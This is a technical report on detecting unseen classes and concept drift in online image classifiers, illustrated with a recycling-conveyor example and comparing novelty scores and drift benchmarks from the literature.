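# Novelty and concept drift in online object classification: detecting unseen classes and recovering lost accuracy

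## Online classification and the ways its data can change

Online classification assigns class labels to inputs that arrive one after another, using a model that can keep learning while in use. Examples include card-fraud checks and camera-guided sorting machines. Textbook machine learning assumes that the inputs a model receives after training come from the same source as its training examples, but an online classifier usually runs long enough for that assumption to fail. Familiar objects change in appearance or become rarer, a new rule changes which label is correct, and occasionally an input belongs to no class in the training data. Researchers call the last of these changes novelty and the others concept drift, though they do not all define the boundary between the two in the same way.

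### One object on a recycling line

A recycling plant might use a camera above a conveyor belt to photograph 1,000 objects an hour, and a classifier to assign each object to one of ten kinds, including drinks cans, clear plastic cups, food trays and cartons, each with its own bin. If the classifier is right 92% of the time, about 80 objects an hour end up in the wrong bin. The objects in their order of arrival form the stream. The ten kinds are the known classes, meaning those in the current model's training data. If a chain of cafés introduces a compostable cup and it starts to appear on the belt, this eleventh kind is an unseen class until someone adds it to the training data.

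When a drinks can is photographed, a neural network turns the image into features, a list of numbers that summarise shape, colour and texture. A further step turns the features into ten class scores that add up to one, perhaps 0.90 for "drinks can" and small remainders for the rest. The class with the highest score is the prediction, and an air jet pushes the can into its bin. The compostable cup goes through the same steps. Its ten scores must also add up to one, and there is no score for "none of these", so the system assigns the cup to one of the ten classes, most likely "clear plastic cup".

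*A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues, 2020) describes a learning loop in which the system computes the class probabilities and also the probability that the input belongs to no known class. If this last probability reaches a threshold, the system stores the input's features in a buffer. A human, or a procedure that groups similar items, then labels the buffered items, and the system uses them to update the model.

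Asking a human for an object's label is called a query. Suppose the plant's staff can check 20 of the 1,000 objects that pass each hour, a label budget of 2%. A can with a score of 0.90 is hardly worth one of those checks, but the cup might be. If the label comes back after two hours, 2,000 more objects have gone by. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues, 2025) defines this label delay as the label's arrival time minus the input's arrival time, and distinguishes delays that are zero, positive or infinite. A zero delay means the label arrives before the next input, which on this line leaves 3.6 seconds. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) calls immediate labels an unrealistic assumption and mentions card fraud, which takes weeks to confirm. On the recycling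 line, the delay is infinite for the 98% of objects that nobody checks.

### Four changes in one distribution

The usual way to sort out the possible changes is to write down the joint distribution P(x, y), the probability that an input x arrives and that y is its right label. It splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) · P(x) = P(x | y) · P(y)

Here P(x) is the distribution of pictures that arrive, P(y) is how common each class is, P(x | y) is what the members of a class look like, and P(y | x) is how likely each label is to be right for a given picture. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) defines concept drift as any difference between P(x, y) at one time and at a later time. It also points out that, by Bayes' rule, a change in one of these factors forces a change in at least one other. The four cases below are therefore easier to separate as descriptions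 of what happens on the belt than as mathematics.

Virtual drift is a change only in which inputs arrive. For example, a drinks company may replace its glossy red can with a matte one, or packaging may arrive faded by the sun. The pictures change, but their correct labels do not. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) remarks that virtual drift may need no handling, since the rule that links inputs to labels has not changed. That would be true of an ideal classifier that had the right label for every possible picture, but a real one has learned the rule only where it had examples. In *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026) describe two ways in which virtual drift can therefore cause errors. The inputs may concentrate in a region that the training data covered thinly, where the learned boundary was always imprecise, or they may come from a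 region that the training data did not cover at all.

Evidence from real conveyor belts favours Cossu and colleagues. For *VisDA 2022 Challenge*, Bashkirova, Mishra and colleagues (2023) collected frames from two sorting plants, in Massachusetts and Vermont, in different seasons, and annotated the same four materials in both. Models trained on frames from the first plant were less accurate at the second. One fell from 47.83 to 30.54 on a 100-point measure of how well predicted and true regions overlap. The look of the waste and the mix of materials both vary between plants and seasons, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed to the drop.

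In the second case, only the class frequencies change. After a holiday, for example, the belt carries more cartons and fewer cans. Suppose that the 92% accuracy is an average over easy and hard kinds of object. Easy kinds make up 85% of the stream, and the classifier gets them right 95% of the time. Hard kinds make up the other 15%, and it gets them right 75% of the time. If the hard kinds grow to 30% of the stream, overall accuracy falls to 89%, although the classifier is as good on each kind as before. Prati and de Faria warn that such a shift can set off false alarms in detectors that monitor the error rate. Frequencies also matter for ambiguous pictures. If a crushed white scrap fits "carton" and "yoghurt pot" equally well, and cartons are three times as common, "carton" is right 75% of the time. If pots become as common as cartons, it is right half the time. The right label for each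 scrap has not changed, only the odds, so this report counts a change in frequencies as virtual drift.

Real drift is a change in which label is right for a given input. If the plant's buyer stops accepting black food trays, for example, they belong with the residual waste from then on. The trays look the same and are as common as before, so the change can't be detected from pictures alone. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that virtual drift can be detected without labels, while detecting real drift typically requires them. Every stored picture of a black tray also now has the wrong label, so remembering those pictures makes a model less accurate.

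The fourth case is the compostable cup. It changes P(x), because pictures of the cup start to arrive, and P(y), because a label that had zero probability now has a positive one. *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (Komorniczak, 2026) therefore treats a new class as a special case of drift that error-monitoring detectors miss until the classifier has adapted to the new problem. This is clearest when nobody has labelled a cup yet, because an error can't be recorded without a label.

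Other authors classify the arrival of a new class differently. Bayram and colleagues treat it as a change in P(y). Cossu and colleagues allow virtual drift to include new labels, provided that earlier inputs keep theirs. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, use "concept drift" mainly for a changed relation between input and target, which is narrower than any of these definitions. This report uses "drift" for a change in P(x, y) for known classes and treats the arrival of an unseen class separately, because fresh examples of the known classes can restore accuracy lost to drift but cannot teach the model to identify a new class.

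The boundary between the two depends more on the label set than on how the object looks. If the plant decided that compostable cups could be sorted with plastic ones, the arrival of the same cups would be virtual drift.

### Sudden changes, slow changes and single oddities

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* describes a drift by its start and end, and calls the distance between them its width. The black-tray rule takes effect overnight, so its width is close to zero and the drift is abrupt. The new drinks can is a gradual drift, because shops sell off their old stock and both designs share the belt for a while. On a line that runs round the clock, four weeks of this overlap covers 672,000 objects. Many authors distinguish incremental drift from gradual drift. In incremental drift, the data changes slowly through intermediate states, as when dust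 builds up on the lens, rather than mixing old and new. Bayram and colleagues note that some treat it as a kind of gradual drift, and that looser usage is sufficient here.

Drift can also recur, as when the December mix of packaging returns each year. Whole classes recur too. In *Detecting recurring and novel classes in concept-drifting data streams*, Masud, Al-Khateeb and colleagues (2011) observed that existing techniques wrongly labelled a class as new when it returned after a long absence. This can easily happen when a system has discarded its old examples to save memory.

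A bowling ball on the belt is an outlier, a single odd input with no successors, whereas a new class consists of many odd inputs that resemble each other. In *Integrating Novel Class Detection with Classification for Concept-Drifting Data Streams*, Masud and colleagues (2009) require a new class to meet two conditions: the unlabelled inputs must lie close together, and they must lie apart from the training data. The bowling ball meets the second condition but fails the first because no similar inputs arrive. The first compostable cup also cannot be told apart from an outlier until more cups follow. Jafarzadeh and colleagues therefore separate a novelty detector, which can decide at once whether each input is known or unknown, from novelty discovery, which has to wait for more unknown inputs before it can group them.

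### Overlapping names

Several research communities have worked on unfamiliar inputs under different names. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) compared five of them in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The sixth in the table comes from work on data streams.

| Name | What its users usually mean |
|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Finding whatever departs from a defined normal state, with all normal data in one block |
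| Novelty detection | Finding inputs that fit no training class, with no need to tell the training classes apart |
| Open-set recognition | Finding those inputs and also labelling the known classes correctly |
| Out-of-distribution detection | For classifiers, nearly the same task as open-set recognition |
| Outlier detection | Picking odd items out of a complete dataset, with no separate training phase |
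| Concept evolution | The appearance of a new class in a stream |

The third and fourth rows differ mainly in how researchers usually build their tests. Open-set researchers tend to split one dataset, such as by training on six of the ten handwritten digits and holding back the other four. Out-of-distribution researchers tend to take the unfamiliar inputs from another dataset, such as photographs of house numbers for a model trained to classify animals and vehicles. The second kind of test can be much easier, which matters when comparing published scores. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, think that the distinction has effectively disappeared in work with vision-language models, which match pictures to text. In that work, an input is unfamiliar if it belongs to none of the classes on the user's list,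 regardless of what was in the model's original training data.

Sorting on the recycling line is an open-set task because the system must keep classifying cans while also detecting cups. This report calls a class like cups an "unseen class". A novelty score is a number that measures how unfamiliar an input is to the model, and a flagged input is one whose score has crossed the threshold. An input can have a high novelty score or be flagged without belonging to an unseen class, as may happen with a badly faded can.

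### Scoring a classifier while it learns

Somebody has to find out whether the 92% still holds. The ordinary method is a held-out test set, but on a stream such a set goes stale, and Oliveira and colleagues note that one cannot always know which examples belong to the current state of affairs. Test-then-train evaluation, also called prequential evaluation, uses the stream itself. The classifier predicts, the label arrives, the evaluator scores the prediction, and only then does the pair go into training. No label can therefore influence the prediction that it grades. Prati and de Faria trace the idea to a 1984 paper by Dawid. The error after t objects is the plain average

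E(t) = (1/t) · Σ loss(yₖ, ŷₖ), for k from 1 to t,

where yₖ is the right label, ŷₖ the predicted one, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

According to Haug and colleagues (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, prequential evaluation, which tests the model on each object before training on it, is the most common strategy in practice, and it gives a more pessimistic figure than a held-out set because it counts the mistakes the model made when barely trained. Later in the stream, a long average is too optimistic after accuracy drops. After 100 hours at 92%, an hour at 80% lowers the overall figure only to 91.9%. Evaluators therefore use a sliding window of, for example, the last 1,000 objects, which would show the full drop to 80%, or a fading factor, which reduces the weight of every older result at each step. A factor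 of 0.999 gives a memory of roughly 1,000 objects.

Scarce labels complicate this. *Active learning for data streams* (2023) includes the label query in the procedure, so the model predicts, decides whether to ask for the label, and then updates. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) points out that the evaluator can then compute the loss only where a label exists. Prati and de Faria object that this estimate is biased when the model's choices determine which labels exist. If the plant's staff check mainly doubtful objects, the score will be much worse than the model's performance on the whole stream. Late labels also make it unclear which prediction to grade, because the model may have revised its prediction by the time the label arrives. On a belt, the first prediction counts because the air jet has already fired.

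The classifier predicts each object's class and computes its novelty score. Flagged objects go to a buffer, where a second procedure looks for groups that may form a new class. Meanwhile, drift detectors, which are statistical tests for change, monitor the pictures and any errors the labels reveal. A query rule selects which objects to have labeled within the label budget. The labels arrive after the label delay, and the model then updates on them using a method designed to preserve what it learned about the older classes.

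## How unseen classes and drift lower accuracy

A classifier with a fixed list of classes gets every unseen object wrong, because it must choose from the list and the right answer is not on it. If p is the share of the stream that belongs to unseen classes, and a is the accuracy on known classes, then

overall accuracy = a · (1 − p) + 0 · p = a(1 − p)

Suppose compostable cups come to make up 10% of the objects on the recycling line. Of 1,000 objects an hour, 900 belong to known kinds, and the classifier gets 92% of those right, which is 828. It gets all 100 cups wrong, so accuracy falls from 92% to 82.8%. This calculation assumes that the mix of easy and hard kinds among the other 900 objects stays the same. Better training on the ten old kinds can recover only part of the loss, since even a perfect score on them would leave overall accuracy at 90%.

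The errors also end up in one bin. Suppose 90 clear plastic cups pass the camera each hour and 83 of them reach the right bin. If all 100 compostable cups land there too, more than half of the cups in that bin are the wrong material. These errors lower accuracy as much as any other 100 errors would, but a buyer of recycled plastic might reject the whole bin.

### Why the failure can be silent

A test set collected before the new cup appeared contains only the ten old kinds, so the classifier still scores 92% on it. The class probabilities may give no warning either. Most neural classifiers end with a softmax, a formula that turns the raw score f of each class into a probability:

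P(class k) = exp(fₖ) / Σ exp(fᵣ), summed over all known classes r

These probabilities depend only on the differences between raw scores. If "clear plastic cup" scores 5 higher than each of the other nine classes, its probability is 94%, whether the raw scores are 15 and 10 or 1 and −4. A known class can therefore get a high probability even when it fits the object poorly, as long as the other classes fit much worse.

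*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a stronger result for networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

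Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot re-enter a region after leaving it. There are finitely many regions, so the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. In that region, the raw score of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where the weights vₖ and the constant aₖ are fixed. The class with the largest vₖ · x eventually has the highest score, and its lead grows in proportion to α. With ten classes, a lead of 2 over each of the others gives a probability of 45%, a lead of 4 gives 86%, and a lead of 8 gives 99.7%. The probability approaches 100% as the input moves further out. This result holds for almost every starting input, provided that the weights of any two classes differ in that region.

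Pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum, so an image cannot be moved outwards indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images. The compostable cup is not far from the training data anyway, since it looks much like a plastic one. Their measurements are more informative for the recycling line than the proof. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. The network's top probability averaged 94.9% on test pictures from those classes and 80.0% on photographs of house numbers. Because confidence fell, it can serve as a crude novelty score, but a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar pictures also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

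Hein and colleagues then trained the network to spread its probability evenly over all ten classes when the input was noise. Average confidence dropped to 26% on house numbers but stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with a hundred other classes. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class to the network and proves that this rules out arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data. Neither result gives much assurance that a network will have low confidence on a new cup that resembles an old one.

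### How drift moves known objects across a boundary

Under drift, the classifier already knows the correct class, but the objects in that class change. Suppose a classifier separates cans from cartons by gloss alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. Cartons average 0.2 and cans average 0.8, so the classifier puts the boundary halfway, at 0.5. Then the drinks company switches to matte cans with a gloss of 0.45, and the unchanged classifier labels them as cartons. In the accuracy formula, drift lowers a and an unseen class raises p. If drift cuts accuracy on the known kinds to 88% while compostable cups make up 10% of the stream, overall accuracy is 79.2%.

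Real drift, such as the black-tray rule, moves the correct boundary instead. Such rule changes are routine in waste sorting. *Efficient Waste Sorting for Circular Economy* (2026) reports that Germany's rules differ between states, municipalities and even districts, and that the need for frequent adaptation limits the practical use of conventional multi-class classifiers. A classifier moved to another town could start making errors on its first day, even if the packaging on the belt is exactly the same.

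Overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy on one class. If cans are 5% of the stream and accuracy on them falls from 92% to 20%, overall accuracy falls by only 3.6 points, to 88.4%. If the plant's staff choose their 20 hourly checks at random, they will find less than one extra error an hour on average, so they will notice the drop late, and later still if labels are slow to arrive. *A.R.I.S* (2026) reports a measured example, though from a fixed test without drift. A sorter for electronic waste scored 82.2% overall on a standard detection measure. It found 94.1% of the circuit boards but only 56.2% of the plastics, and it labelled 27% of the plastic pieces as circuit boards.

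### Training on wrong predictions

A system that is short of labels may train on its own predictions as if they were correct. In the gloss example, suppose it stores 100 cartons, 100 glossy cans and 100 matte cans, with the matte cans mislabeled as cartons. The average gloss of its "cartons" rises from 0.2 to 0.325, and the halfway boundary moves from 0.5 to 0.56. The classifier now mistakes cans with a gloss between 0.5 and 0.56 for cartons, though it used to get them right, and the system adds them to its mislabeled examples in the next round. With correct labels, the same 300 pictures would have moved the boundary down to 0.41, and the classifier would have labeled the matte cans correctly.

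For the new cup, an hour of this adds 100 compostable cups and 83 real plastic ones to the examples of "clear plastic cup". Training on them makes the model more confident that compostable cups are plastic, which makes these cups harder to flag as unfamiliar. The system would look excellent throughout if measured against its own labels. Keeping only high-confidence predictions, as designers often do, helps only if the wrong ones have low confidence, and the house-number result suggests that many will not.

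### Losses on pictures ordered by date

Researchers measure how much drift lowers accuracy by training a model on older data and testing it on newer data. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) did this for five datasets, two of which contain images. Yearbook contains portraits of American high-school students from 1930 to 2013, which the model must label as male or female. The other image dataset contains satellite pictures, which the model must sort into 62 types of land use. Both tasks keep the same classes throughout, so unseen classes don't contribute to the drop in accuracy.

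On portraits from after the 1970 split, accuracy averaged 79.5% and was 63.1% in the worst period, compared with about 50% for guessing. Yao and colleagues compared 13 training methods, including several designed for changing data, and none was consistently better than standard training. The method that did best on the portraits averages the network's weights from several points in training. It reached 84.3% on the portraits but only matched standard training on the satellite pictures.

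In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) tested 21 models on the same portraits. For each yearly cutoff from 1905 onwards, they retrained every model on all portraits up to the cutoff and tested it on all later years. Twelve models learned from the portraits alone. The other nine used frozen pretrained encoders, which are networks already trained on large image collections. Their weights stay fixed while a small final layer learns the new task. One of these encoders is CLIP, which learned from images paired with text.

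| Study | Model and training data | Accuracy on held-out pictures from the training period | Accuracy on later pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Standard training, portraits before 1970 | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Yao and colleagues | Standard training, satellite pictures 2002–2015 | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Holzinger and Colletti | Convolutional network, portraits to 1944 | 98.8% | 81.4% |
| Holzinger and Colletti | CLIP, portraits to 1944 | 94.3% | 69.9% |
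| Holzinger and Colletti | Convolutional network, portraits to 1978 | 86.8% | 88.8% |
| Holzinger and Colletti | CLIP, portraits to 1978 | 69.9% | 74.8% |

Averaged over all cutoffs, the most accurate networks lost about 14 points on later years and the frozen encoders lost 8 to 10. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the models that fit their training period most closely degrade fastest. But that average includes very early cutoffs at which most models were close to guessing and had little accuracy to lose. At the 1944 cutoff the order is reversed: CLIP lost about 24 points and the convolutional network lost 17. The best convolutional networks were also still more accurate on later years, averaging about 79% against 58% to 71% for the frozen encoders. For someone choosing a model for a sorting line, accuracy after the change probably matters more than the size of the drop.

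The 1978 rows are odder, since 18 of the 21 models did better on later portraits than on those from the cutoff year. Holzinger and Colletti take the comparison figure from that single year, so the result could be explained by the 1978 portraits being hard to classify. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) proposes metrics, tested on the same portraits and satellite pictures, that are intended to separate a model's failure to adapt from harder data. Yao and colleagues also found higher accuracy on portraits from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s, so elapsed time alone is a poor guide to the loss of accuracy.

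Wildlife cameras are closer to a camera over a belt, because they stay in one place while the scene changes. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, divided the records of 546 such cameras into intervals of roughly a month or more. They started from BioCLIP 2, a pretrained model that can classify more than 800,000 species, updated it on a camera's past pictures and tested it on the next interval. For 20 cameras, they report accuracy averaged over species, so rare animals count as much as common ones. The original model scored 75.8%, but after plain retraining on all the labelled past pictures it scored 53.2%, and accuracy fell at all 20 cameras.

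Jeon and colleagues attribute that drop to the shift between intervals combined with a severe imbalance in the data, as the two most common species make up about 71% of a typical camera's pictures. Wrong labels cannot explain it, because the updates used true ones. A recipe that changes fewer of the model's weights and compensates for rare species reached 82.2%. The same recipe reached 90.4% when the training pictures came from all intervals, including future ones. The gap of about eight points roughly indicates how much accuracy is lost by not training on future pictures, though the second model also had more pictures to learn from.

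### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the car's software classified her as the car approached at about 44 miles an hour.

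| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
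| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software had a "pedestrian" class, so she did not belong to an unseen class, and the investigators did not describe anything like drift. But the software never gave her that label, and its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time her label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, which it needed to predict her path. The "other" label, meant for unknown objects, did not help, because the software treated such objects as stationary. When the label stayed "vehicle" or "bicycle" for more than one reading, the software assumed she was travelling along the lane.

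The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid reacting to false alarms. After that it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because even the hardest braking Uber's design allowed could no longer prevent the collision. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour.

The NTSB named the human operator's failure to watch the road and the system, not classification, as the probable cause. Her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, as well as Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving. In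 Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes. The company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019).

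## Scoring a single input for unfamiliarity

A label such as "other" is useful only if the software can tell which objects belong under it, and it usually does this with a novelty score. The six scores below all work on a classifier that has finished its ordinary training. Some use only the raw class scores, called logits, and others measure how far the object lies from the training examples. Each score is higher for a less familiar object.

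### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The simplest score uses the highest softmax probability:

novelty = 1 − max P(class k)

Using the maximum softmax probability as a score assumes that the classifier won't give any known class a high probability when the object is from an unseen class. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) introduced this score as a baseline for later methods, and reported that the probability on its own is a misleading measure of confidence.

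A second score uses the largest logit:

novelty = −max fₖ

This assumes that a known object produces strong evidence for at least one class. The energy score pools the evidence for all classes:

energy = −log Σ exp(fₖ), summed over all known classes k

The sum inside it is the denominator of the softmax formula, which the softmax probability divides out. Suppose a classifier with three classes (carton, yoghurt pot and can) produces these logits for two objects:

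| Logits | Highest probability | Largest logit | Log-sum-exp (energy with the sign reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 7.3, 0 | 0.67 | 8 | 8.4 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 2 | 2.4 |

The first object could be a crushed white scrap that looks very much like a carton and nearly as much like a yoghurt pot. The classifier has strong evidence for both classes, so the object is probably known but ambiguous. The second could be a compostable cup, which fits "carton" slightly better than the other classes but fits none of them well. Both objects have the same highest probability, but their other two scores differ clearly. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives a real example with two images, one familiar and the other an unfamiliar house number. Their top probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, but their log-sum-exp values were 11.19 and 7.11.

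The overall level of the logits often measures familiarity in practice, but the usual training loss doesn't directly force it to. Adding 6 to all three logits of the second object gives 8, 7 and 6 without changing its probabilities or the loss. The largest logit and the energy tend to agree, because with ten classes the log-sum-exp exceeds the largest logit by at most log 10, or 2.3.

### Scores from distances

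The Mahalanobis score, which *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applied to neural networks, measures the distance from an object's features z to the closest class mean μₖ:

novelty = minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

Here C is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together. Suppose clear plastic cups have an average transparency of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and an average height of 11 cm with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and the two features are uncorrelated. A compostable cup of average height with a transparency of 0.7 is four standard deviations away, so it scores 16. A plastic cup of average transparency that is 15 cm tall is two standard deviations away, so it scores 4. If we didn't divide by the normal variation, the tall cup would score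 much higher than the compostable one.

The formula assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that many networks violate both assumptions. The length of the feature vector varied much more than a bell-shaped cloud would allow, and images with short vectors received low novelty scores whether they were familiar or not. Scaling every feature vector to length one before computing the distance mostly fixed this. For one network, the share of pictures from unseen classes that were accepted as known on a difficult test fell from 58.2% to 31.3%.

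The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of a class. It stores the scaled features of the training examples and measures the distance to the k-th closest one:

novelty = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Nearest-neighbour scoring assumes that unseen objects land where stored examples are sparse. Using the distance to, say, the tenth neighbour instead of the first prevents one odd training picture from making similar objects look familiar. This would not help a system that had already stored 100 compostable cups as plastic ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) notes that modern search methods can find the neighbours within milliseconds even among billions of images, so search time is unlikely to matter on a belt with 3.6 seconds per object.

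OpenMax, which *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) introduced, changes the classifier's output instead of adding a separate score. As *MetaMax* (2022) describes the method, it first averages the logit vectors of each class's training examples. It then takes the correctly classified examples that lie furthest from their class average and fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to their distances. When a new object arrives, OpenMax uses these distributions to judge how extreme its distance from each of the leading classes is, and reduces those classes' logits accordingly. In the original method, whatever it removes goes to an additional "unknown" class:

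f′ₖ = wₖ · fₖ and f′(unknown) = Σ (1 − wₖ) · fₖ

If "clear plastic cup" has a logit of 8 and the object is far enough from the class average that w is 0.25, the class keeps 2 and "unknown" gains 6. A softmax then turns the scores for all eleven classes into probabilities. The method assumes that one average represents each class well and that a handful of extreme examples marks its edge. In the original experiments, fitting to more of these extreme examples made OpenMax better at rejecting unseen images, but beyond 20 examples, performance on the known classes started to fall.

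### Setting the threshold

Designers usually set the threshold using known objects, because unseen ones aren't available beforehand. The recycling plant could take 2,000 known objects that the network never trained on, sort their novelty scores from lowest to highest, and use the 1,900th as the threshold. About 5% of known objects will then exceed it, as long as conditions on the belt don't change. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) also sets its nearest-neighbour threshold at a quantile, using the distances within a reference set. Held-out objects are safer to use than training examples, which tend to look too familiar because the network has fitted them closely.

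This fixes the average rate of false flags but not how they are spread over classes. When Müller and Hein set a 5% threshold on 1,000 classes, the ordinary Mahalanobis score flagged known pictures from only 634 of them. Scaling the features raised the number of classes to 728. On the belt, a 5% average could send staff 30% of the crumpled food trays and almost no cans.

Accepting slightly more false flags sometimes lets a detector catch many more unseen objects. Meiri, Dubin and colleagues (2025) tested this on internet traffic in *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic*. Raising the share of rejected inputs from 10% to 30% improved the true detection rate by up to 60%, while the false detection rate rose by less than 10%. The best method also changed with the rejection rate.

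Researchers usually compare novelty scores with two measures. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen unseen object has a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen known one. If two unseen objects score 3 and 9, and three known ones score 1, 2 and 4, the unseen object scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is about 83%. Random guessing gives 50%, and AUROC can be calculated without choosing a threshold.

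The false-positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR@95, evaluates a single threshold. In most of the work below, "positive" means known. The threshold is set to accept 95% of known objects, and the FPR@95 is the share of unseen objects it also accepts. Some researchers instead count unseen objects as the positives, so their FPR@95 is the share of known objects flagged when the threshold flags 95% of unseen ones. The two numbers can differ widely, so it's worth checking which one a paper uses. The results below call the first one "unseen pictures accepted".

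### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 10,000 objects pass the camera, 1% of them belong to unseen classes, and the threshold flags 80% of unseen objects and 5% of known ones. This is quite a good detector, but it flags 495 of the 9,900 known objects along with 80 of the 100 unseen ones, so only 14% of its 575 flags are correct.

If π is the share of unseen objects, d the share of them that the detector flags and f the share of known objects that it flags, then

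share of flags that are right = π·d / (π·d + (1 − π)·f)

With a stricter threshold that flags only 1% of known objects, 34% of flags would be correct, but the detector would miss half of the unseen objects. If compostable cups grow to 10% of the stream, 64% of flags at the original threshold would be correct, without any improvement to the detector. Flags are therefore least reliable when a new class has just appeared.

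AUROC doesn't change with π, and benchmarks often contain about as many unseen pictures as known ones, so a detector can look much better in published results than it would on a belt. The flags are still useful, though. If the staff use their 20 hourly checks on randomly chosen flagged objects, they will find nearly three unseen objects an hour on average, compared with one every five hours if they choose at random from all objects.

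### Results for similar and distant classes

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) made the first large comparison under common rules, covering about 40 methods. Their largest test used a standard network trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For this test, they divided five sets of unseen pictures into near and far, which in practice meant hard and easy. Müller and Hein later ran most of the same scores on the same five sets, but with 44 different networks.

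| Score | AUROC, near classes (Zhang and colleagues) | AUROC, far classes (Zhang and colleagues) | Unseen pictures accepted, 44 networks (Müller and Hein) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 76.0% | 85.2% | 52.7% |
| Largest logit | 76.5% | 89.6% | 49.0% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% | 53.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4% | 74.3% | 42.5% |
| Mahalanobis, scaled features | – | – | 34.9% |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 71.1% | 90.2% | 48.9% |
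| OpenMax | 74.8% | 89.3% | – |

For near classes, the 2016 baseline did about as well as the later scores in this table. The Mahalanobis score was the worst of the six in 2023 and the best of the five retested in 2025, so a ranking from one network is a poor predictor of the ranking on another. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 scores on 56 networks that had the same architecture but different training. The kind of unseen picture explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The combination of network and score explained another 21%, more than either the network or the score did on its own.

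Newer networks have made distant classes fairly easy to detect. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) ran 21 scores on a strong recent network and reported the best one for each test set. These best scores accepted 1.2% of unseen plants and 5.8% of a broad mix of everyday pictures as known, but 33.1% of images from classes picked for their similarity to the known ones.

They also built a harder set from 655 pictures that were labelled in ImageNet as one of its 1,000 classes but show something else, such as a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray. The best score accepted 65.0% of them. People had already mislabelled these pictures, so the set is harder than a typical new class would be. But a compostable cup that looks like a plastic one is closer to this case than to the unseen plants. The other figures are slightly better than a sorting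 line would achieve, because its operator can't pick the best of 21 scores after seeing the answers.

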